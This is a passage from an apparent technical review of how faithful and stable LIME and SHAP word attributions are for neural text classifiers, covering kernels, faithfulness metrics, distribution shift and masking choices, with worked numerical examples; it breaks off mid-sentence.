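# How Reliable Are LIME and SHAP Explanations of Neural Text Classifiers Under Distribution Shift and Manipulation?

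## How LIME and SHAP explain a text classifier's prediction

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a document, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or a probable diagnosis for a patient's account of symptoms. A neural text classifier does this with a neural network, a long series of numerical operations whose settings, called parameters, are learned from labelled examples. The network splits the document into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and outputs a probability for each label. The larger version of BERT, a Google language model on which many text classifiers are built, has roughly 340 million parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them why a particular review was given a 92% probability of being positive.

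LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, 2017) explain a prediction by assigning a number to each word. This number, called a *feature attribution*, is positive if the word raised the probability of the label and negative if it lowered it. The full list for one document is a *post-hoc local explanation*, post-hoc because it is computed after training and local because it concerns a single prediction. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) still describes the two methods as the most widely adopted of their kind. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that applies attribution methods to models ranging from early BERT variants to large language models.

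Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which includes an experiment that shows what the scores are for. They trained a support vector machine, an older, non-neural kind of classifier, to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly, but the LIME scores for one post put much of the weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Readers could tell from the scores, but not from the accuracy figure, that the classifier would do badly outside this collection. Using the scores this way assumes that they describe the classifier correctly.

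### LIME

LIME treats the classifier as a black box. It uses only the probabilities the classifier returns for input texts, so it doesn't need access to the parameters.

LIME begins by making *artificial texts*, which are copies of the document with some words deleted. If the document has *d* distinct words, LIME draws a number *s* between 1 and *d* uniformly at random for each copy, then removes *s* of the distinct words, also chosen at random. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) point out in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that this removes every occurrence of a chosen word, so if "good" appears ten times and is picked, all ten are deleted. LIME makes 5,000 artificial texts by default. On average, a copy loses about half of its vocabulary, so LIME explores a wide "neighbourhood" of the document, and many of the texts in it don't read like anything a person would write.

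The classifier then returns a probability for each artificial text, and LIME weights each text by its closeness to the original. Write a copy as a string *z′* of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each word still present, so that the original is a string of ones. In the 2016 paper the weight is

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *D* is a distance (the cosine distance, for text) and *σ* is a width that the user may choose. Mardaoui and Garreau show that in the default text version the weight depends only on the share *t* = *s*/*d* of deleted words:

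$$\psi(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.25$$

A copy missing a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one missing half gets 0.50, and one missing nine tenths gets 0.02. The weight doesn't depend on which words are missing, so deleting "not" counts as the same distance as deleting "the".

The last step fits a *surrogate model*, a simple linear model *g* that imitates the classifier *f* on these weighted texts. Ribeiro and colleagues state the whole procedure as a minimisation:

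$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

The loss is the weighted squared error of the imitation. The term *Ω* keeps the explanation short because it is zero if at most *K* words have non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise. Solving this exactly takes too long, so the 2016 algorithm chooses *K* words with the Lasso, a regression that drives small coefficients to zero, and then fits those words by least squares. The current LIME package fits a ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients slightly. Its automatic setting picks words one at a time if the user wants six or fewer, and by the size of their weights otherwise. The coefficients of *g* are the word scores.

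Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of artificial texts grows, and they calculated those values for two kinds of simple classifier. For a linear classifier on TF-IDF features (word counts that give less weight to words common in the whole collection), a word's LIME score is close to its true coefficient times its TF-IDF value, as one would hope. For small decision trees, the words on which the tree branches get large scores. Neural classifiers are neither linear nor small trees, so these two results do not directly apply to them. Mardaoui and Garreau also know of no principled way to choose the width *ν*, and the choice can change the sign of a score. In one of their examples, the score of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

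A smaller mismatch is that LIME deletes words, while a BERT classifier processes tokens. A word is often split into several tokens, so deleting one word may remove more than one token. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) assumes for simplicity that words and tokens are the same when it describes LIME.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

SHAP starts from a problem in economics. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the earnings of a group among its members when each member's usefulness depends on who else is there. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to predictions. The words are the members, and the classifier's output is what they divide. Let *F* be the set of words and *v*(*S*) the output when only the words in *S* are present. The Shapley value of word *i* is

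$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in output when word *i* is added to the words in *S*. The fraction weights these changes so that the sum is the average change from adding word *i*, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time to an empty text.

Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP's scores are the only additive scores with three properties. Under *local accuracy*, the output for the empty text plus all the scores equals the output for the full document. Under *missingness*, an absent word scores zero. Under *consistency*, if the classifier changes so that a word's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other words are present, that word's score must not fall. LIME sets its weights by a rule of thumb, and its scores can violate local accuracy, consistency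 or both.

Shapley values are unique only for a given *v*(*S*). A classifier has no output for a text with an unknown word, so someone has to decide how to handle missing words. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as the expected output given the words in *S*, which would require averaging over all possible values of the other words. They approximate this either by treating the features as independent or by replacing the missing ones with a fixed reference. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) regard how to handle missing features as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution and the source of much disagreement between methods.

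For text, these methods usually replace a word with a filler, and the choice of filler affects how much the word appears to contribute. The SHAP library's tutorial *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* uses DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, as a sentiment classifier. For "I like this movie." the log-odds of the positive label (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other label) are 5.16. Replacing "like this" with two mask tokens lowers them by 4.56, to 0.60, but replacing it with three dots lowers them by only 0.94, to 4.22.

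Computing the formula exactly is out of the question for most documents, since *M* words have 2<sup>*M*</sup> subsets and thirty words already have more than a billion. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose approximation, gets around this with LIME's own machinery. They showed that a weighted linear regression recovers the Shapley values exactly if one drops the penalty *Ω*, keeps the squared error and gives each artificial text the weight

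$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where |*z′*| is the number of words still present. The weight is infinite for the empty text and for the full document, which forces the surrogate model to match the classifier at both ends. In practice the software builds these two conditions in as constraints and fits the rest on a sample of subsets. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) puts KernelSHAP into a common framework of local function approximation, as a linear model fitted to masked copies of the input under this particular weighting.

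The Shapley kernel and LIME's default kernel weight the altered copies of a document very differently. For a document of ten words, the Shapley kernel gives 0.1 both to a copy that lacks one word and to a copy with only one word left, and its weight falls to about 0.0014 for a copy with five words left. LIME's default gives 0.98 to the copy that lacks one word and 0.02 to the copy with one word left. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) warned that the choice of kernel has a large effect on how a method divides non-linear effects, of which negation is one, among features.

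### A worked example

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the text "not bad" a positive score of 0.8, an empty text 0.5, "not" alone 0.4 and "bad" alone 0.1. A word's Shapley value is the average change in score from adding it, taken over every order in which the words can be added. Adding "not" first moves the score from 0.5 to 0.4 (−0.1), and adding it second moves the score from 0.1 to 0.8 (+0.7), so its Shapley value is 0.3. For "bad" the changes are −0.4 and +0.4, so its value is 0. The two values add up to 0.3, the difference between the scores for the full and empty texts, as local accuracy requires.

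KernelSHAP reaches the same values through its regression. A plain linear fit that weights all four texts equally also reaches them. In that fit, the coefficient of "not" is the average score with the word (0.6) minus the average without it (0.3). The plain fit matches KernelSHAP for any two-word text, but generally not for longer ones.

LIME's default weights lead somewhere else. If each of the four texts enters the fit once, the full text has weight 1, the one-word texts have about 0.50 each, and the empty text has 0.0003. The empty text practically drops out. What remains is three texts and three coefficients, and the fit passes almost exactly through all three, with 0.7 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad". (The real package would not draw the four texts evenly, so its output for so short a document would differ again.)

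| Text | Classifier's score | Equal weights | KernelSHAP | LIME's default weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| not bad | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *Score for "not"* | | *0.3* | *0.3* | *0.7* |
| *Score for "bad"* | | *0* | *0* | *0.4* |

No linear surrogate model can reproduce all four scores, because the effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" is present. The weighting determines where the error falls. The equal-weight fit is off by 0.2 on all four texts. KernelSHAP is exact on the full document and the empty text but off by 0.4 on each single word. The fit with LIME's weights is exact near the document but predicts a negative probability for the empty text.

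A score of 0 for "bad" means that the word's effects in the two orders cancel. The word is still relevant, since deleting it halves the classifier's score. A score of 0.4 is equally correct, but it measures the effect of deleting the word from this particular text. A clinician or judge who sees only a coloured bar next to a word cannot tell which of these the bar measures. The LIME package does return a measure of fit, *R*², with the scores. In this example, *R*² is 0.36 with equal weights and above 0.99 with LIME's weights, so a high value shows only that the fit is good among the texts that carry weight.

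### Other algorithms under the SHAP name

Several programs are called SHAP, and the one people run on neural text classifiers is often not KernelSHAP. In the SHAP library's sentiment tutorial, the general command selects the Partition explainer, which arranges the tokens in a tree of nested groups and computes Owen values, a version of Shapley values for grouped features. According to the SHAP documentation, the number of calls to the classifier grows with the square of the number of features if the tree is balanced, whereas it grows exponentially in an exact KernelSHAP run. Some of the scores in the tutorial's output are for whole phrases. ferret, a library for explaining text models, runs the same command under the name SHAP.

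GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP (also written DeepLiftSHAP) instead use the network's internals. The *Algorithm Descriptions* page in the documentation of Captum, a widely used explanation library, describes both. GradientSHAP adds random noise to the input, picks a random point on the line between the input and a baseline, and computes the gradient there, which is the slope of the output with respect to each input number. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between input and baseline and averages over many repetitions. DeepLIFT takes the difference between the network's outputs for the document and for a reference input, and traces it back through the layers. DeepLIFT SHAP averages the result over many baselines. Both SHAP methods assume that the input features are independent. GradientSHAP also assumes that the explanation is linear between the input and the baseline, and DeepLIFT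 SHAP approximates the Shapley values of a linearised version of the network.

A word is either present or absent, so for text these gradient methods operate on embeddings, and the user then has to combine the values for each token. Unlike LIME and KernelSHAP, they do not depend on a sample of texts with deleted words, so a weakness of GradientSHAP or KernelSHAP may not apply to the other.

Default settings also differ between libraries. The LIME package draws 5,000 artificial texts and fits its surrogate model to probabilities. The LIME in the Interpreto library draws 100 and fits to logits, the raw outputs before the network converts them into probabilities. Captum's *KernelShap* page lists a default of 25 samples. The output scale alone can change which feature ranks first. In the SHAP tutorial, the word "good" in one review scores 0.268 on the probability scale, and the next highest score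 is 0.059. On the log-odds scale, the same word scores 1.422, slightly behind a four-token phrase with 1.448. A study that states only that it "used SHAP" leaves most choices of this kind unspecified, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP with a few experiments, none of them on text. They compared sampling efficiency on decision trees, ran tests on handwritten digits, and asked people recruited online to divide credit for simple made-up scores. In one task, a sickness score was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither, and the most common answer among 30 people was closer to SHAP's than to LIME's. This is evidence that Shapley values match intuitions about fair credit in very small problems, but it does not bear on whether SHAP's scores for a BERT classifier are right.

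### Measuring faithfulness

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what drove the classifier's prediction. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label, proposed two measures of faithfulness that many later studies use. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of the predicted label for document *x*, and let *r* be the top-scored words.

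$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

*Comprehensiveness* is the fall in confidence when the top-scored words are removed, and a high value is good. *Sufficiency* is the fall in confidence when only those words are kept, and a low value is good. A negative sufficiency means that the classifier became more confident without the rest of the text. Both results depend on how many words count as top-scored, so DeYoung and colleagues average over cut-offs at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

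For "not bad" with "not" as the single top word, comprehensiveness is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and sufficiency is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If "bad" is the top word instead, comprehensiveness is 0.4 and sufficiency is 0.7. Random word rankings would average 0.55 on both measures. This average faithfulness score is the *random baseline*, and the other scores mean little without it.

DeYoung and colleagues' results show why LIME's scores need to be compared with random scores on the same dataset. On film reviews, with a BERT-based classifier, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for random scores, and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.330. On e-SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs, LIME's sufficiency was much worse, at 0.389, but random scores also did worse, at 0.487. Across the seven datasets, the random baseline for sufficiency ranged from −0.026 to 0.487. LIME did better than attention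 weights and simple gradients on both measures in every dataset except a set of long medical articles, on which the classifier itself performed poorly. The comparison did not include SHAP.

These results are encouraging for LIME, but the test suits it. LIME scores words by how the prediction changes when they are removed, and both measures also judge explanations by removing words. On film reviews, attention weights best matched the passages people had marked, scoring 0.417, against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. Attention weights did worse than LIME on faithfulness, however, so an explanation that looks right to a reader can be the less faithful one.

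Some researchers rescale the measures. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, turn sufficiency round so that higher is better, and relate both measures to the output for a blank input, written 0:

$$\text{Suff}(r) = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; p(x) - p(r)\bigr)$$

$$\text{NormSuff} = \frac{\text{Suff}(r) - \text{Suff}(0)}{1 - \text{Suff}(0)}, \qquad \text{NormComp} = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\; p(x) - p(x \setminus r)\bigr)}{1 - \text{Suff}(0)}$$

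The reversed sign can easily confuse readers who compare papers. The normalised scores are meant to run from 0 to 1, but the formulas guarantee this only if the blank input gives the lowest confidence. In "not bad" it does not, so the values for "not" are −0.33 and 2.33 unless they are clipped to 0 and 1. Normalising also does not make classifiers comparable. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), which introduced this kind of rescaling, found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend heavily on the model and can keep fluctuating during training after accuracy has levelled off. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend relying on an attribution method outside the training domain only if it beats the random baseline, and they judge faithfulness by the size of the margin.

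### Stability and the comparison of two explanations

*Stability* is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Researchers can test it by running LIME twice on the same document and classifier, retraining the classifier on the same data, or changing a word or two without altering the document's meaning. In the first test, any difference between the explanations is *sampling noise*, which comes only from which artificial texts LIME drew and how many. If someone chooses an edit to change the explanation while keeping the predicted label the same, the edit is an *adversarial rewording*.

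An explanation method can be stable without being faithful to the classifier. For example, a method that scored words by their place in the alphabet would always give the same scores, but those scores would contain no information about the classifier. And if a retrained classifier relies on different words, a faithful explanation has to change.

To measure stability one needs a number for how similar two explanations are. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, give an example from a DistilBERT classifier that assigns diagnoses to descriptions of symptoms. A patient complains of heartburn, choking and vomiting. An adversarial rewording changes one "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". The six words with the highest LIME scores before and after are:

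| Rank | Original text | Reworded text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | heartburn | heartburn |
| 2 | eat | choking |
| 3 | vomit | puked |
| 4 | choking | eat |
| 5 | feel | like |
| 6 | lot | pain |

The simplest measure is the *Jaccard similarity*, the number of words that two lists *A* and *B* share divided by the number of different words in both together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The lists share heartburn, eat and choking, and together they contain nine different words, so their Jaccard similarity is 3/9, or 0.33. It ignores the order of the words and depends on where the lists are cut off. Burger and colleagues report 0.72 for this pair, which the top six words alone cannot produce, but their lists continue past the sixth word.

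*Rank-biased overlap* (RBO) gives more weight to agreement near the top. It compares the first word of each list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on down to depth *k*, and discounts each further step by a factor *p* between 0 and 1:

$$\text{RBO}(A,B,p) = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{:d} \cap B_{:d}|}{d}$$

Here *A*<sub>:*d*</sub> is the set of the first *d* words of *A*. The overlaps between the two lists at depths one to six are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 3/4, 3/5 and 1/2, so the sum is 0.740 with *p* = 0.5. Two identical lists of six words would score 1 − *p*⁶ = 0.984 rather than 1, and dividing by this maximum raises the result to 0.752. The correction is much larger with *p* = 0.9, where the maximum is 0.469 and division raises the result from 0.296 to 0.631.

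The same pair of explanations is 33% or 75% similar, depending on the measure, and the choice of measure can decide whether an attack on an explanation counts as a success. Both measures also treat "vomit" and "puked" as entirely different words, and neither uses the scores. "Heartburn" had by far the highest score in both lists, 1.77 before the change and 2.16 after it. A doctor would probably consider the two explanations much the same.

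### Distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. For the newsgroup classifier, a shift occurs when posts arrive without the old headers. Chrysostomou and Aletras call test data *in-domain* if it comes from the same source as the training data and *out-of-domain* if it comes from elsewhere, such as when a classifier trained on short film-review sentences is used to label restaurant reviews. Data also shifts over time as vocabulary, topics and labelling rules change.

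Distribution shifts can be classified by how the documents, *x*, and their correct labels, *y*, change. In *covariate shift*, the distribution of documents, *P*(*x*), changes, but the correct label for any given document stays the same. For example, a second hospital may use different abbreviations for the same diseases. In *label shift*, the proportions of the labels, *P*(*y*), change, but documents with a given label read as before, as when influenza notes become more common in winter. In *concept shift*, the relation *P*(*y* | *x*) changes, so the same text now has a different correct label, for example because "sick" has become a word of praise or a new guideline has redefined a diagnosis. Real cases usually combine these shifts.

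The distinction between concept shift and covariate shift matters because LIME and SHAP describe the classifier's behavior, not the true relationship between texts and labels. A pure concept shift does not change a fixed classifier's output for a given text, so the explanation should not change either, even though the prediction may now be wrong. Under covariate shift, the classifier receives unfamiliar documents, and both its predictions and the word scores may become less dependable. This happens to some extent even when the document is familiar, because LIME and KernelSHAP query the classifier with artificial texts that have half their words missing or masked, unlike most of its training data.

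## Why unnatural test inputs affect the explanation

The classifier's scores for these unfamiliar artificial texts can determine which word an explanation ranks first. In the "not bad" example, the classifier gave the document a score of 0.8, the empty text 0.5, "not" 0.4 and "bad" 0.1. Suppose a second classifier returns the same scores but gives "bad" alone 0.5. Adding "not" first still changes the score by −0.1, but adding it second now changes it by 0.3, so the Shapley value of "not" falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Adding "bad" changes the score by 0 when it is added first and by 0.4 when it is added second, so its Shapley value rises from 0 to 0.2. The ranking reverses, although both classifiers give the real document 0.8. It also reverses under LIME's default weights.

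| Score for the fragment "bad" | Shapley value of "not" | Shapley value of "bad" | LIME score of "not" | LIME score of "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The same thing can happen in longer documents. For a document of *M* words, subtracting the Shapley value of word *j* from that of word *i* gives

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr]$$

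Every text in this sum lacks either word *i* or word *j*. The full document's score cancels out because it adds the same amount (1/*M* of itself) to every word's value. That score helps determine the total of all the words' values, but the ranking of any two words depends entirely on artificial texts.

### What LIME computes from the artificial texts

The limiting values that Mardaoui and Garreau derived for LIME's coefficients have a simple form if the width *ν* is large, so that all artificial texts count about equally. The coefficient of word *j* in a document with *d* distinct words is then approximately proportional to

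$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x) \mid w_j \in x\bigr] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k \neq j}\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x) \mid w_k \in x\bigr]$$

The first term is the classifier's average score over artificial texts that still contain the word. The second is roughly its average score over texts that contain some other word. The original document contains every word, so, as with Shapley values, its score does not distinguish between them.

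The coefficients are also linear in the classifier, so the explanation of a sum of two functions is the sum of their explanations. We can therefore isolate the effect of odd responses to fragments by writing the classifier as *g* + *e*, where *g* responds sensibly to every text and *e* is an error that is zero on real documents. LIME then returns the explanation of *g* plus that of *e*, and Shapley values split in the same way. If *e* depends only on how many words are missing, it adds the same amount to every word and does not change their ranking, but if it depends on which words remain, it can change the ranking, and drawing more artificial texts will not remove this effect.

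Mardaoui and Garreau's result for linear classifiers includes a case where the distortion is harmless. At large kernel widths, LIME gives each word about 1.36 times its true contribution. The classifier rescales its TF-IDF feature vector to a fixed length, so when LIME deletes words from a text, the remaining words get more weight than they had in the original. Without the rescaling, the factor would be 1. Because the factor is about the same for every word, it doesn't change how the words are ranked.

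The theorem ignores LIME's word-selection step, and it guarantees that the coefficients are close to their limiting values only for a number of artificial texts that grows with the ninth power of *d*, far more than the default 5,000. In practice, far fewer texts were enough. For a small decision tree and a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, the coefficients from 100 runs at the default setting agreed well with the theory. No comparable formula describes *e* for BERT, so it has to be measured.

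### How far the artificial texts are from real ones

Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, repeated LIME's original newsgroup experiment on 717 test posts. Their classifier was again a support vector machine, trained on word counts. For each post they compared *n* artificial texts with the *n* most similar training posts, using a kernel two-sample test based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

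$$\text{MMD} = \sup_{h \in \mathcal{F}} \bigl(\mathbb{E}_x[h(x)] - \mathbb{E}_y[h(y)]\bigr)$$

The test searches a broad family of functions for the function *h* whose average differs most between the two samples. The MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and the test rejects equality when the estimated MMD exceeds a threshold.

At the 5% level, the test detected a difference for 417 of the 717 posts with *n* = 2, for 710 with *n* = 10, and for all of them with *n* = 20 or more. Rahnama and Boström then ran the test on the classifier's outputs for the two sets. They call this label shift, though not in the usual sense. The test detected a difference for 239 posts with *n* = 2, 515 with *n* = 20 and 716 with *n* = 100.

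These rejections are weaker evidence than they seem because all the artificial texts for a post are cut from that post, whereas its neighbours are other people's posts. A sensitive test would therefore detect a difference even if every artificial text were perfect English. The shift is also only loosely related to the quality of the explanations. Rahnama and Boström measured the fidelity of the surrogate model *g* as 1/(1 + |*f* − *g*|), where *f* and *g* are the two scores for the predicted document. They considered the values hardly better than random, but found only "in some cases" that fidelity fell as the shift grew. In a second experiment, with photographs and a deep network, they found stronger shifts and lower fidelity.

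Unlike a classifier that counts words, BERT can react to broken grammar. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) measured how much accuracy BERT classifiers lose on incomplete texts. Deleting one token lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on film-review sentences, 4.9 on e-SNLI sentence pairs and 1.1 on MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions with long passages. On LIME's artificial texts, the losses were 16.4, 25.7 and 17.9 points. Some of this loss is expected, since a person who sees half of a review will also misjudge it more often. Still, the figures show that methods that remove one word at a time stay much closer to normal conditions than LIME does.

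Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Faithful to Whom?*, give an example that loss of information can't fully explain. A film-review classifier gave the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. They replaced its words with the token for unknown words, starting with the most important. After they had replaced "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", the probability was down to 71.7%. It then rose to 94.8% when only "words" was left, even though five unknown words followed by "words" don't suggest praise.

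They also examined the networks' internal representations, averaging the outputs of the second-to-last layer into one embedding per text. On short film reviews, masking just two important tokens moved the embeddings well away from those of real reviews. The size of the shift can differ considerably between similar networks. On longer Wikipedia comments, masking about half the tokens shifted the average embedding by 0.40 in cosine similarity for BERT, but by only 0.15 for RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT.

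### Whether an odd response makes the explanation wrong

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept that the explanation correctly describes how the classifier responds to fragments. They argue that, for a single trained classifier, confidence clearly fell because the words were removed. But they object that people expect an explanation to show what the classifier learned from its data, and part of what it shows comes from another source.

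Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, the software replaces the word with a mask token and compares the model's two scores. The model never saw a lone mask token in training, so its score for one depends largely on random initialization and technical settings, and every explanation depends on that score. Hase and colleagues call such explanations *socially misaligned* because they don't mean what readers take them to mean. I find it hard to see how a user could detect this from the word scores alone.

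Hase and colleagues address this with *counterfactual training*, in which each training batch also contains a copy of every text with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and improved accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. A classifier trained this way learns to estimate the probability of a label given the remaining words, which is close to the conditional expectation in SHAP's definition. Only someone who trains the classifier can use this method, and it produces a different classifier, so it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain one already in use. Hase and colleagues also don't claim that it completely removes the influence of the random seed.

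### The same problem in faithfulness scores

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also rely on incomplete texts, so how the classifier handles fragments affects the test as well as the explanation. Crothers and colleagues studied a related measure, *fidelity*. They masked tokens in order of importance until the predicted label changed, then subtracted the average share of masked tokens from 1, so higher values are better. They measured importance with integrated gradients, not LIME or SHAP. Integrated gradients adds up the network's gradients between an empty reference input and the document.

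| Dataset | F1 score, BERT / RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT / RoBERTa | Label never changed, BERT / RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.910 / 0.920 | 0.491 / 0.455 | 35% / 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.903 / 0.907 | 0.304 / 0.118 | 9% / 86% |
| Civil Comments | 0.836 / 0.830 | 0.103 / 0.050 | 88% / 94% |
| Climate-change tweets | 0.650 / 0.746 | 0.678 / 0.722 | 5.5% / 14% |

On Wikipedia comments, the two classifiers have equally good F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that allows for rare classes), yet BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. About 91% of these comments are not toxic, and masking words in a polite comment is unlikely to make it toxic. A classifier that keeps the same label as words are masked is therefore behaving sensibly, but it gets a poor fidelity score. Extra training on attacked texts raised BERT's fidelity on Civil Comments from 0.103 to between 0.321 and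 0.805, depending on the attack, but barely changed it on film reviews. Crothers and colleagues conclude that fidelity scores cannot be used to tell which of two classifiers is more interpretable, but are still meaningful for comparing explanation methods on one classifier.

Pham and colleagues found that two methods of scoring single words each did best on the test that removed words the same way. One method deletes the word, and the other replaces it with words predicted by BERT. On film reviews, deletion scored 0.424 and replacement 0.473 (lower is better) when the test deleted words, but replacement scored 0.492 and deletion 0.507 when the test used BERT replacements. The ranking reversed in the same way on e-SNLI. Pham and colleagues expect the sufficiency and comprehensiveness metrics to have the same bias.

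Hase and colleagues also compared LIME with a random search, which draws many random sets of words and keeps the set with the best faithfulness score. This is a much harder comparison than the random baseline because the search directly optimises the measure used to judge it. Each method could query the classifier about 1,000 times per explanation. On sufficiency, random search beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. On comprehensiveness, LIME did better on three of the five datasets with ordinary classifiers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, counterfactual training lowered random search's best comprehensiveness score from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Hase and colleagues explain that high scores are easier to reach when fragments are unfamiliar, since some subset of words will usually push the classifier's confidence to one extreme.

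### Deletion, mask tokens and generated replacements

If fragments cause the problem, removing words less disruptively may help. Each way of doing this assumes something about what it means for a word to be missing.

| How "not" is removed from "not bad" | What the classifier receives | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "bad" | A shorter text differs from the original only in what the word contributed |
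| Mask token | a mask token and "bad" | The classifier treats the token as carrying no information |
| Generated replacement | "very bad", "too bad" and so on | The language model's guesses are a fair sample of what could have stood there |

Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random from film reviews and sentence pairs, and compared the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers under five removal techniques. The two best techniques were replacing the tokens with mask tokens and stopping the network from attending to them. Deleting the tokens was up to 4.7 points worse than the best technique with RoBERTa on film reviews. Replacing their embeddings with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than using mask tokens with BERT. Averaging over generated replacements was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best technique. However, accuracy may not fairly measure how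 natural these texts are, because a replacement can add evidence for the wrong label, as when a language model fills a gap in a favourable review with "terrible".

Mask tokens can still bias the result. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) measures this bias as a change in the classifier's overall distribution of predictions when features are missing. It proposes a correction, MCal, that needs only the output probabilities. However, correcting the overall distribution may not correct errors that depend on which words remain, and those are the errors that change the word rankings.

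Generated replacements look like the obvious solution, but they fail in their own way. *Input marginalization* averages the classifier's output over the words a language model suggests for a gap:

$$\sum_{\tilde{x}_i} p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, \tilde{x}_i)$$

Here *x*<sub>−*i*</sub> is the text without word *i*. In a sentence about hot air balloons, BERT predicts the missing "hot" with a probability of 0.9997. The method therefore replaces "hot" with "hot", and the word scores almost zero however much the classifier relies on it. The score stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues randomized the parameters of the classifier's final layer, which they did three times. BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time across their three datasets, so such cases are not rare. They found no evidence that the method works better than simply deleting one word.

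A related fault affects Shapley values that average over likely values of the missing features. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, tested this on tabular data from 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of ten features, but the other seven also received non-zero scores because they were correlated with those three. The drawback of natural-looking inputs is therefore that the scores reflect which features predict each other as well as what the model does with them.

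Replacing words instead of just deleting them is more useful for LIME, which removes many words at once. Pham and colleagues filled the gaps in LIME's artificial texts with BERT's top suggestions. They then removed the top-scored words from the film-review data, retrained the classifier and measured its accuracy, which should fall further if the words were informative. The filled-in version did slightly but consistently better than ordinary LIME on this test, but it agreed slightly less well with the words people had marked.

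In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains. For each text, they had a large language model write 20 fluent variants that kept some words and replaced the rest, half meant to preserve the label and half to change it. Using BERT classifiers and 50 texts per dataset, they measured how well the word scores separated the words people had marked from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

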